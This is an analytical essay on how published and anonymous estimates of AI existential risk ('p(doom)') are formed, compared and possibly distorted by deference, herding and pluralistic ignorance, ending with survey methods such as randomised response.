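Suppose Eva, Femi and Gus are equally well informed about AI. Their independent impressions of p(doom) are 50, 10 and 5 per cent, and none of them can find a mistake in the others' reasoning. Eva has no special reason to trust herself over Femi or Gus, so she might adopt the average, about 22 per cent.

A standard way to score forecasts supports her. Count the outcome as 100 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't, and penalise each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome:

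| | Eva (50) | Femi (10) | Gus (5) | Mean of the three penalties | Penalty for the average forecast (22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 2,500 | 100 | 25 | 875 | 469 |
| Catastrophe | 2,500 | 8,100 | 9,025 | 6,542 | 6,136 |

The average forecast's penalty is 406 points lower than the forecasters' mean penalty, whether or not there is a catastrophe. Gus does better than the average forecast if there is no catastrophe, and Eva does better if there is one, but someone who can't tell in advance who the best judge is should prefer the average to a forecaster picked at random.

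The first objection to deferring is that the result depends on the choice of peers, who in Hinton's case were the people he happened to know. When The Conversation put his 10 to 20 per cent to five experts and asked whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no. Anyone who deferred to that panel would probably arrive at a lower figure than someone who deferred to METR's staff. People who choose their friends partly for their views can therefore end up deferring to opinions they already hold.

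Averaging can also waste evidence. Suppose that Eva, Femi and Gus all started at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and that each then studied something the others had not. Eva's evidence multiplied the odds by 9, Femi's left them unchanged and Gus's multiplied them by 9/19, so their estimates became 50, 10 and 5 per cent, which average about 22. Someone who had seen all the evidence would reach odds of 9 to 19, or 32 per cent. If Hinton's high impression came from some understanding of neural networks that his friends lacked, he should have moved less than halfway towards them, and his listeners lost information when he left that impression out.

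### Counting the same evidence more than once

If Eva, Femi and Gus each state only the average, a listener who takes their statements for independent judgements will think that three experts agree exactly on 22 per cent. But the experts' impressions differ by a factor of ten, and Eva's 50 accounts for more than three-quarters of the average.

A listener who averages the three stated estimates is not misled, because three estimates of 22 per cent have the same average as the three impressions. But if the listener also starts at 10 per cent and counts each 22 as fresh evidence, they reach 63 per cent, about twice the 32 per cent that the evidence supports.

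The error can also last indefinitely. Suppose Hana joins the group with an impression of 2 per cent. She mistakes the three stated figures for impressions, averages them with her own and says 16.75 per cent. Ivan, whose impression is also 2 per cent, averages it with the four figures he has heard and gets 16.75 too, as does everyone who follows with the same impression and method. After a hundred such newcomers, the group's average impression has fallen below 3 per cent, but each newcomer still says about 17.

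This is close to an informational cascade, even though everyone states an exact number. Hana and Ivan cannot work out what evidence lies behind the earlier figures, because nobody has told them that those figures already include other people's views. If Eva, Femi and Gus had stated both of their estimates, as Hinton did to METR, the error would not have arisen.

An anonymous researcher quoted in AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* shows how this can happen among real experts. The researcher, an associate professor of computer science who also works on the alignment team of a major AI company, gives a 25 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 and an 85 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment. The researcher's reasons for being confident of not having been fooled by bad arguments included a good record of calibration (events called 70 per cent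 likely, for example, happened about 70 per cent of the time), the poor quality of the counterarguments, and the "social proof" of accomplished people who hold the same view.

The researcher conceded that the evidence was more speculative than governments usually want before adopting expensive policies. With evidence like that, it is reasonable to use accomplished colleagues as a check. But if the researcher's agreement also reassures those colleagues, each of them is counting some of their own confidence as outside support. Concern for reputation need not be involved, since the researcher spoke anonymously.

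### How tight the cluster is

Several of the best-known figures for p(doom) lie between 10 and 25 per cent, though they answer different questions.

| Person | Stated figure | Date | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 10% | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century |
| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% | July 2023 | AI turning out "catastrophic" |
| Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission | About 15% | 2023 | Not specified |
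| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | 2024 to 2026 | AI wiping out humanity, over 30 years, 20 years or no stated period |
| Lex Fridman | 10% | June 2025 | Apparently AI killing everyone at any time |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum | 12% | August 2025 | "P(doom)", in a filmed debate |
| Dario Amodei | 25%, earlier 10–25% | September 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" |
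| Elon Musk | About 20% | Various | Usually quoted without a definition |

These eight are a minority of the 39 well-known people whose estimates circulate in public. Ten others give 70 per cent or more, and six give less than 10 per cent. Most of the remaining fifteen offer only a lower bound or a wide range, such as the 5 to 50 per cent from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. William MacAskill's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent would make him a ninth member of the cluster, but he has also given 1 to 10 per cent.

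Some public figures have given estimates far from 10 per cent. Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.9 per cent and higher, Eliezer Yudkowsky over 95 per cent and the physicist Max Tegmark over 90 per cent. At the low end, Yann LeCun has said less than 0.01 per cent and the investor Marc Andreessen zero.

The cluster looks tighter in the press because the people in it are often quoted together. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gives figures or comparisons from five people, and three of them (Musk, Amodei and Hinton) fall in the 10 to 25 per cent band. On CNN in August, the presenter recited the range of 10 to 20 per cent, and Hinton responded by calling such numbers guesses. Scribner quotes that response but writes that Hinton "put the number" at 10 to 20 per cent, so a reader would still think Hinton had just confirmed his estimate.

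Compilers also copy from one another and lose detail. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, took their twelve estimates from Wikipedia, PauseAI and another author. They give the same warning as PauseAI about definitions and time spans, but print Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent without his higher impression. They print 50 per cent for Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 2022 Karnofsky had written only that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 or above 90 per cent, a range whose midpoint is 50.

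### Forecasters with reputations to protect

Professionals might shade their forecasts towards a consensus even when nobody punishes dissent directly. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein consider managers who want to look able. Able managers tend to receive similar information because it reflects the same truth, while poor managers receive noise. An audience can therefore treat agreement as a sign of ability, and a manager who follows a colleague shares the blame if both are wrong.

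In a simplified version, each of two experts has a 50 per cent chance of being able. Able experts always see the truth, and the others guess at random between two answers. If the second expert agrees with the first, a trusting audience should raise its confidence in the second expert's ability from 50 to 60 per cent. If they disagree, it should fall to 33 per cent. An expert whose own clue contradicts the first speaker's answer can therefore protect their standing by repeating that answer.

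Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), show that incentives can pull forecasters toward the consensus or away from it. Suppose the consensus forecast for inflation is 2 per cent, a forecaster's own data point to 4, and an honest forecast would be halfway between, at 3. If the forecaster says 3, an audience that expects honesty will infer that the data pointed to 4. But the forecaster expects inflation to be 3, and wants the audience to think the data pointed to the right answer. Saying 2.5 would lead the audience to infer that the data pointed to 3.

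Once audiences learn to expect such shading, Ottaviani and Sørensen find, forecasts become vague but are no longer biased towards the consensus. In a contest where only the closest forecaster wins, forecasters instead exaggerate their differences, because matching everyone else would mean sharing the prize.

P(doom) fits these models awkwardly, because Ottaviani and Sørensen's audiences compare forecasts with what happens. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to credit the people who predicted it. A safe decade would be only 1.1 times as likely under a 1 per cent forecast as under a 10 per cent forecast, so it would be weak evidence about which forecaster was better. An expert's reputation therefore has to depend on other things, such as agreement with respected colleagues or the attention that an extreme figure attracts. Those pressures could produce both a cluster and outliers, but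 so could sincere disagreement, and both Yampolskiy and LeCun have argued at length for their positions.

The models also explain Hinton's case poorly. In the simplified version, if the audience is 99 per cent sure that the second expert is able but unsure about the first, its confidence in the second falls only to 98 per cent when the two disagree. A retired Nobel laureate has very little to gain from herding. The argument applies better to junior researchers, whose estimates rarely appear on public lists.

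Rounding accounts for much of the cluster near 10 per cent. Every number in the table except Buterin's 12 is a multiple of five, and people who consider catastrophe a serious risk but not the most likely outcome have few round numbers to choose from. Hinton dismissed 1 per cent as silly and compared a 10 per cent risk to a bus nobody would board. Two people with impressions of 8 and 14 per cent could both say "ten" without knowing each other's estimates.

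Deference explains how Hinton and the Forum author moved down from about 50 and 42 per cent to the same narrow range, but they are the only two people here who disclosed their estimates both before and after deferring. Selective quotation explains why the public rarely hears Hinton's higher figure. Neither process requires anyone to protect a reputation, and in both cases people would give the same answer if asked anonymously.

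At least one prominent person has left the cluster without obvious harm. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, raised his estimate from about 20 per cent to over 80 in roughly two years and kept his post. His organisation exists to reduce the risk, so a high figure does him less harm than it might do an executive with products to sell. Amodei would be a better test of reputational pressure, but he has given no anonymous answer to compare with his public estimate of 25 per cent.

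## What staff at AI safety organisations said anonymously

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent a survey to about 117 people who studied long-term risks from AI. Forty-four replied, and he published their answers without names in *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021). He wrote directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI passed the survey on to colleagues.

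Bensinger asked how likely it was that each of two causes would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. For "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", the median answer was 20 per cent and the mean about 30. For "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended", which is closer to the usual meaning of p(doom), the median was 30 per cent and the mean about 40. Individual answers ranged from about 1 per cent to about 99.

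Many respondents added that their numbers were unstable or depended on how they read the question. One, answering anonymously, gave 50 per cent for the question on AI systems going against people's intentions, but thought the figure would be more like 15 per cent on the most plausible narrow reading.

### Differences between employers

Respondents could name their employer but did not have to. On the question about AI systems going against people's intentions, their answers differed greatly by organisation:

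| Employer named | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Any organisation except MIRI (22 people) | 28% | 26% |
| None (17 people) | 45% | 35% |
| All respondents | 40% | 30% |

No respondent gave DeepMind as their affiliation. Selection would produce a gap like the one between MIRI and OpenAI staff, since Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and people who share his pessimism have more reason to work there. Colleagues may also have talked each other into similar views.

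The seventeen people who didn't name their employer gave higher figures than those who named one other than MIRI. One possible explanation is that people with alarming estimates were more inclined to hide where they worked. Another is that some of the seventeen worked at MIRI. If five or six did, and answered as their colleagues there had, that alone would explain the difference.

### A second survey with lower answers

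In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent an anonymised survey to 135 researchers and received 75 replies (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Their list covered four of the organisations Bensinger surveyed and many smaller groups, such as AI Impacts and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The median estimate of the probability that AI would ever cause an existential catastrophe was 10 per cent, and the mean was 23 per cent.

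The 2020 survey's definition covered deliberate misuse of AI as well as AI that acts against its users' intentions, so its estimates should have been higher than Bensinger's, but they were lower. One of the people who ran it suggested that this was partly because a smaller share of its respondents worked at MIRI. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked there, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. That can't be the whole explanation, because leaving out the five known MIRI staff lowers Bensinger's mean only from 40% to about 35%.

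The form of the question may also have affected the answers. Bensinger let people write any number, while the 2020 survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10 per cent and only two above 90. He thought the list made low answers look normal. His own survey may have encouraged high answers, because respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and put a high probability on AI risk, and some had been following a forum argument in which he defended that view.

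Two anonymous surveys of largely the same field, less than a year apart, produced median estimates of 10 and 30 per cent. A 20-point gap between anonymous and signed estimates would therefore be weak evidence that anyone had misstated their beliefs.

### Whether signed estimates were lower

The anonymous estimates Bensinger collected seemed at first to be higher than most published ones. A reader who kept a database of published estimates ranked Bensinger's results about fourth highest out of roughly fifteen, above those of Toby Ord, Joseph Carlsmith and Paul Christiano.

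Bensinger had expected something like this. He thought that people who call a risk unlikely but worth worrying about sound like sober scientists, while people who call it likely sound like crackpots. He thought the same pressure had led institutions to understate the risk of Covid in early 2020. Pessimists might also fear causing a panic or being blamed for one, or might not want to put in the work of defending an unusual view. And if the first few people to publish happened to be optimists, they could start a cascade of low estimates by encouraging other optimists to speak and discouraging pessimists.

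One commenter had felt this pressure. In two conversations with people who might be put off by a high probability of powerful AI arriving soon, the commenter gave figures that seemed uncharacteristically low, and noticed only afterwards. The commenter did write 65 per cent in the anonymised 2020 survey, but felt uneasy about it because they expected respected colleagues to say 10 per cent.

The database's maintainer was not persuaded that people shaded their public estimates downwards. If they did, anonymous surveys should generally give higher estimates than signed ones, but three earlier anonymous surveys, including the one from 2020, had lower averages than Bensinger's.

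Matching the definitions more closely removes much of the apparent gap. In 2021 Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, published an estimate under his own name of about 5 per cent for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Clarke and colleagues had also asked in August 2020 about the next 50 years, or until 2070, and the median anonymous answer was 5 per cent. The match isn't exact, because their question included more kinds of catastrophe than Carlsmith's and the mean answer was 12 per cent. Carlsmith raised his public estimate to over 10 per cent in 2022.

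Christiano's estimates are harder to compare with Bensinger's median of 30 per cent. In 2019 he put the loss to the future's expected value from failing to align AI at about 10 per cent, well below that median. In 2023 he gave 22 per cent for an AI takeover and 46 per cent for an irreversibly damaged future. He may have become more worried, or he may have been answering broader questions.

Yudkowsky's stated p(doom), by contrast, is higher than the average his institute's staff gave anonymously. In April 2022 he announced on LessWrong that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, and his stated figure is now over 95 per cent.

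| Estimate | Anonymous or signed | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Anonymous | Median 5%, mean 12% | Any existential catastrophe due to AI within 50 years |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Signed | About 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Anonymous | Median 10%, mean 23% | Any existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time |
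| Ord, 2020 | Signed | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century |
| Christiano, 2019 | Signed | About 10% | Expected value lost through failing to align AI |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Anonymous | Median 30%, mean 40% | A drastically worse future because AI goes against people's intentions |
| Bensinger, 2021, MIRI staff only | Anonymous | Median 70%, mean 80% | The same |
| Yudkowsky, later figure | Signed | Over 95% | Not specified |

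Other people also put their names to high figures, despite any pressure to sound moderate. Buck Shlegeris, who now runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, both had estimates in the database that were higher than Bensinger's average. A commenter in the forum discussion *No one in the industry seems to think they are writing their own death warrant* cites 65 per cent from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI.

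### When a gap would show falsification

Even a clear gap between anonymous and published estimates could arise without anyone misstating their beliefs, because the people who publish estimates are not a random sample. Suppose ten researchers privately believe 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. An anonymous poll of all ten would give a mean of about 31 per cent. If only four of them publish their estimates, honestly giving 5, 5, 10 and 30 per cent, the mean of the published estimates is 12.5 per cent.

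The public hears the same four estimates whatever the reason for the other six's silence. If they are busy, reputation has nothing to do with the gap. If the three most worried keep quiet for fear of looking like cranks, that is the mild kind of falsification.

Showing falsification in the stronger sense would take anonymous and signed answers from the same people, and neither 2021 publication contains such a test.

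Bensinger removed names from his spreadsheet before publishing it, so he could see at least some of them. For MIRI staff, that meant a colleague might read their answers. He also published a chart that marked each answer by employer and by technical or strategy work, which could be enough to identify someone in a group of a few dozen people who know each other's opinions. A respondent who worried about this might have given a safer number, and the survey would then understate any gap between stated estimates and private belief.

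Non-response is a larger source of uncertainty. Of the 117 people Bensinger invited, 73 did not answer. The mean for all 117 would stay at the published 40 per cent if the non-respondents held similar views to the respondents, but would fall to about 21 per cent if their answers had averaged 10 per cent. Bensinger found no sign that MIRI staff had replied at a much higher rate than others, but worried people may still have replied more readily within each organisation.

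Some motives also remain when people answer anonymously. The keeper of the database admitted that a high estimate would make his own work on AI seem more important, and a person can want to believe that even in private. Clarke and colleagues asked what the risk would be if effective altruists, rationalists and like-minded people did no further work on AI safety and governance. The median estimate rose from 10 per cent to 25 per cent. Many respondents belonged to those movements, so they were also estimating how useful their own work was.

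### What the spread of answers suggests

Bensinger's respondents gave answers across almost the whole scale. Strong pressure to conform across the field should have narrowed that range, at least among people who doubted that the survey was really anonymous. The spread counts against one accepted number for everyone who works on AI risk, though each organisation could still have its own. The five respondents from MIRI are too few to settle whether that is so.

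Respondents to the 2020 survey also disagreed about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Clarke and colleagues described five scenarios, including takeover by a superintelligent system, war and deliberate misuse. They asked respondents to assume that a catastrophe had happened and to divide 100 per cent between these five and "other". Individual respondents thought some scenarios clearly likelier than others, but they disagreed so much about which ones that all the scenarios had about the same average probability. If newcomers were simply adopting an official explanation along with an official number, one scenario should have had a higher average than the rest.

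Neither survey asked whether a figure was the person's independent impression or already took other people's views into account. One of Bensinger's readers proposed asking for both kinds of figure and predicted that those adjusted for other people's views would be closer together. If that is right, the wide spread means that many respondents had not deferred much, or had deferred to different people.

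### Dissent under people's own names

Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer for FAR AI, a safety research organisation, talked to 17 specialists and asked them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. *Big Picture AI Safety*, the write-up, reports that they disagreed with the field's standard views more than the interviewer had expected, and that the field is more divided than an outsider might infer. Seven people accepted to some degree the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The rest cannot be assumed to agree with either side, because the interviews did not all cover the same topics.

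Most of the quoted critics allowed FAR AI to print their names. Alex Turner argued that the assumptions behind the takeover story no longer fit AI systems, which usually understand what people mean by a request. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1 per cent and worried more about extreme inequality becoming permanent, which she put at around 5 per cent. Nine of the 17 thought the field relied too much on abstract arguments, in particular those of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI, said the community's record had quite possibly been harmful.

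These interviewees evidently did not think that disagreeing would ruin them. But the interviewer had chosen them partly for their diversity of opinion, and several were senior enough to speak freely. Nobody at MIRI was available when the interviewer approached it, so most of the criticism of MIRI went unanswered. Criticising MIRI may have been the comfortable thing to do among these interviewees.

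Four interviewees complained that people in the field don't think enough for themselves. Turner objected to "hero worship" of a few leading thinkers, and Ole Jorgensen suspected there were "lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". An anonymous survey would miss such deference, because these people believe the estimates they give. Detecting it would require asking people for their reasons, and several interviewees found it hard to give theirs. The interviewer often had to push for a concrete story of how things might go wrong, and many people had little confidence in their probabilities or thought the question unhelpful.

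### Newer evidence from 2026

The 2020 and 2021 surveys predate ChatGPT, and the field has since grown and changed. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders of work on catastrophic risk, polled attendees. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) gives the answers, without names, of 59 attendees who agreed to publication. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and the mean was 34 per cent.

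The middle half of the answers were between 14 and 50 per cent, and the full range was 5 to 95. The most common answers were in the twenties, but nine people said 70 or more. The lowest answer at this meeting was higher than the lowest in Bensinger's survey. The question did not mention AI, and one respondent based their estimate of extinction mostly on other dangers, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

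A critic in the comments said such a poll can manufacture agreement when organisers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, give them memos by central members of the group, poll them, and then report that leaders in the field agree. The organisers accepted that they had selected for one cluster of opinion, but replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos and that the survey showed a wide range of views. Another commenter listed five groups the critic might have had in mind, including MIRI, Anthropic and academic machine learning, and an attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented.

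In the same discussion, Shlegeris gave a signed estimate of about 35 per cent for the chance of an AI takeover within ten years, which is higher than the anonymous median for a period seven times as long. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time, which implies about a 9 per cent chance of extinction by that route. Whether his signed estimates appear higher or lower than the anonymous ones therefore depends on which figure is quoted.

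Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, surveyed 25 researchers about AI that carries out AI research, but didn't ask for a p(doom). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that 14 of them ranked such AI as a serious or primary risk. That ranking can't be compared with a percentage someone has given under their own name.

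A petition shows that some company employees prefer to withhold their names. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by staff of leading AI companies, asked the US government in July to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. It warned of "a real risk" that progress would outrun people's ability to control AI, but gave no probability. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026).

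Of those, 267 (24 per cent) signed anonymously. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan had signed the same text by name, so open hostility from those two employers seems an unlikely reason for anonymity. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers or future employers. Others may have feared managers who were less sympathetic than company leaders.

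## Whether researchers can predict their colleagues' views

Anonymous p(doom) figures from safety staff record what they believe, but staff can still misjudge how many colleagues agree with them. In the 2020 survey, one respondent uneasily wrote 65 per cent and correctly expected colleagues to say about 10. If most colleagues had also privately thought 65, the respondent would have mistakenly felt out of step with them.

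That second situation is pluralistic ignorance. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, stresses that a group in this state is confidently mistaken about where it stands, rather than unsure. The psychologist Daniel Katz found an early example when he surveyed American students around 1930. Most white fraternity members told him they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet they consistently voted against it, believing that most other members objected.

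### The campus drinking studies

The classic evidence comes from four studies of drinking at Princeton University, published by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller in 1993. *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation* (Wardwell, 1999) describes them in detail. In the first, students rated how comfortable they were with drinking habits at Princeton, and then how comfortable the average undergraduate was. They rated themselves well below the average student. A few students could be right about that, but a whole cross-section can't be, because their own ratings make up the average. They also thought that other students' opinions varied less than they did.

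The second study varied the order of the questions and asked about friends instead of the average student. The gap remained.

In their third study, Prentice and Miller questioned second-year students in September and again in December. Over those weeks, the men's attitudes moved towards what they had mistakenly believed was the norm, but the women's did not.

The fourth study examined students' responses to a new campus ban on beer kegs. Students tended to think that others disliked the ban more than they themselves did. Those who felt this difference were less willing to collect signatures against the ban or spend time planning a protest. They were also less inclined to attend reunions or donate to the university later.

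An earlier survey by Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz illustrates how large such an error can be. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, report that almost two-thirds of the survey's respondents chose a moderate statement about drinking as their own view, and fewer than 20 per cent chose either of two more permissive ones. But over 60 per cent picked one of the permissive statements as the general attitude on campus.

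The error lasts because everyone helps to produce the evidence for it. Students with doubts go along with the drinking, and other students see only that. Each student knows that their own cheerfulness is partly for show but assumes everyone else's is sincere. Miller adds that people overestimate how plainly their feelings show. If students think their own unease is obvious and see none in others, they conclude that nobody else is uneasy.

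P(doom) could work the same way. Suppose a safety organisation has 20 researchers, and fourteen privately put the risk at 5 per cent while six put it at 60 per cent. The six raise the subject at lunch and the others nod, so each doubter guesses that only two or three colleagues agree with them. If doubters would speak up only if they believed they had seven allies, they all stay silent, and a new recruit hears the same conversation. Pluralistic ignorance thus sustains a reputational cascade even if nobody punishes dissent. At a company where the worried staff stay silent, the same process would keep stated estimates down.

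In this example, publishing the results of an anonymous poll could end the cascade quickly, because all fourteen would learn that the other thirteen privately agreed with them. Schroeder and Prentice tried something similar with 452 new Princeton students. They randomly assigned some groups to hear about the misperception and discuss it, and others to discuss how to make responsible personal decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, students in the first set of groups reported drinking significantly less than the others, although these results relied on self-reports from only some of the original students.

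An anonymous poll has to be done early, though, because by December the men in the third study had sincerely shifted their own views towards the norm they had imagined.

### What alignment researchers got wrong about each other

In early 2024 AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, in a separate survey, about 250 effective altruists who were not doing technical alignment work. Nearly all of them found the surveys through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. One of these posts, AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers*, promised anonymity. The company gave 40 dollars to charity for each eligible response.

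Respondents saw each statement about their field twice. They first rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed with it themselves, and later how far they thought their community as a whole believed it. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, published that May, reports several large gaps:

| Group | Topic | Own views | Predicted views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years | Most did not expect it | Colleagues generally expect it |
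| Alignment researchers | Whether advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive | Clear lean towards no | Lean towards yes |
| Alignment researchers | Significant progress on alignment before AGI | More hopeful than predicted | Not particularly hopeful |
| Effective altruists | How promising work on AI and other existential risks is | Mean of 3.84 out of 5 | Mean of 4.43 |
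| Effective altruists | Whether causes aimed at the far future should be the movement's main focus | About 25% agreed | Over 40% agreement |

AE Studio reports no results about p(doom). Its closest results concern timelines, hope of progress and support for pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, which more than 60 per cent of the alignment researchers favoured. Researchers thought their colleagues expected AGI sooner, and had less hope of progress, than they did. Effective altruists overestimated how highly their movement rated work on AI risk. If people misjudged their colleagues' p(doom) in the same direction, they would overestimate it, and someone with a low figure would have a reason to keep it quiet. This is only an extrapolation, because a person can expect AGI soon and still think it will probably go well.

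These respondents assumed, on average, that others were unlike themselves, which is pluralistic ignorance. AE Studio calls these gaps a false-consensus effect, but Miller uses that term for people's tendency to assume that others are like themselves.

The rating scale may have exaggerated some of the gaps. Someone certain that most effective altruists mildly favour a cause might tick "strongly agree" when asked whether the community favours it. The average prediction would then be higher than the average opinion, though nobody had made a mistake. This ambiguity can't easily explain why the researchers put their colleagues on the opposite side of a question, as they did on timelines and on mixing capabilities with alignment work. However, two respondents complained that the capabilities questions were unclear.

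Another objection is that the respondents may not have represented the researchers whose views they were predicting. One reader had abandoned the alignment survey because it seemed long and badly worded, and suspected that those who finished it were mostly junior. If so, the predictions could have been right about the field and wrong only about the sample. AE Studio answered that the survey took about 15 minutes, that roughly 80 per cent of the alignment sample had funding for their work, and that about three-quarters had been doing it for more than a year. In the same sample, 18 per cent said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, but this figure is harder to interpret because some of those organisations may be very small.

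Someone with survey data from 2020 raised a similar challenge to the result for effective altruists, arguing in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that the most involved members do put far-future causes first. AE Studio replied that almost everyone in its sample was highly engaged, but conceded that the respondents' predictions were closer to the 2020 result than their own opinions were. Perhaps opinion had shifted since 2020 and members' beliefs about each other's views had not caught up, a lag that Miller finds in many studies of changing attitudes to race and gender.

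People could have formed these mistaken impressions without anyone hiding a belief. AE Studio notes that the causes that receive most funding match the predictions better than they match members' own opinions, so respondents may have inferred what the movement thinks from where its money goes. Miller's review also describes many cases where a vocal minority misleads everyone else. At Vassar College in the early 1970s, students overestimated how liberal their classmates were, apparently because the most liberal students and staff were the most visible.

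The alignment researchers did accurately predict how promising their colleagues considered various lines of technical research. People may exaggerate their preferences among research methods less than their alarm about AI, because those preferences are probably weaker signs of belonging to the field. The survey can't confirm that explanation, but the accurate predictions make it unlikely that the respondents were simply careless.

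### The 2026 forum polls

In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, polled opinion on 15 disputed questions about alignment. The organisers wrote that people they had spoken to had "very different intuitions" about where the alignment community stood. This could mean that researchers cannot predict each other's views, but it could also mean that people had different ideas of who belongs to "the alignment community".

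CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* compares 1,444 votes on the Effective Altruism Forum with the private answers of a panel of 14 researchers. Everyone used an 11-point scale, which CaML converted to run from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree).

The two groups differed most on whether extra effort should go to s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) before existential risks. Forum voters leaned against this (−1.2) and the panel leaned in favour (+1.2). Most forum voters (84 per cent) agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect their internal workings, while the panel was close to evenly split (+0.4).

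These differences provide little evidence for or against pluralistic ignorance. A reader counted about five of the 14 panellists who seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and at least two more who focused on suffering. CaML accepted this as a fair criticism. It doesn't report asking anyone to predict how others would vote, so the conflicting intuitions its organisers had heard remain untested. None of the polls it describes included a question about respondents' p(doom).

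A more basic difficulty is that anyone predicting the result would have had to guess how other voters read the question, as well as what they believed. In the comments, one participant declined to answer because their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on the definitions. Another changed a vote considerably after learning what CaML had meant. On whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, people who agreed tended to compare the attention the issue gets with the moral stakes, while people who disagreed compared it with ordinary opinion.

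A survey of p(doom) could avoid much of this by defining the outcome and the deadline, then asking respondents for their own estimate and their guess at their colleagues' median. The guess can be checked against the median of the reported estimates as soon as the survey closes, whereas forecasting tournaments need special methods to score questions that nobody can resolve. The comparison still depends on people reporting their own estimates honestly. Statisticians and economists have developed ways to encourage honest reporting, two of which would suit this problem.

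### Randomised response

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed using a random event to hide each respondent's answer. The respondent uses something like a coin toss, and the interviewer never sees the result (Blair, Imai and Zhou, *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, 2015).

A survey could ask staff at AI companies, "Do you tell colleagues a lower p(doom) than you believe?" Each person tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails. If 65 per cent of respondents say yes, about 50 of those 65 points come from people who got heads. The other 15 come from the half who answered honestly, so the true rate is about 15 out of 50, or 30 per cent.

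A manager who saw one employee's "yes" would learn fairly little. Out of every 65 people who say yes, 30 shade their figure, so the chance that this employee does rises from 30 to 46 per cent. A "no" isn't protected in this way, since only people who got tails can say it. That would matter for a question like "Is your p(doom) above 10 per cent?", where either answer might embarrass someone. Rolling a die instead can protect both answers, if a one means "say yes", a six means "say no" and anything else means "tell the truth".

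This protection requires a much larger sample. To estimate a true rate of 30 per cent to within 5 points, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, a surveyor would need about 320 honest answers to a direct question but about 1,400 answers with the coin. A coin survey of AE Studio's 125 alignment researchers would have given a range of roughly 13 to 47 per cent. Even the 1,134 people who had signed the Pacing the Frontier petition by late July 2026 would have been slightly too few.

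A surveyor can reduce the noise by forcing fewer answers. If chance forced a "yes" only one time in six, about 540 people would be enough, but there would be a 72 per cent chance that anyone who answered "yes" really shades their figure. *Optimal Differentially Private Randomized Response Designs to Collect Sensitive Binary Data* (2025) notes that surveyors mainly need an accurate estimate, while organisations that use the technique to generate artificial data from real records put privacy first.

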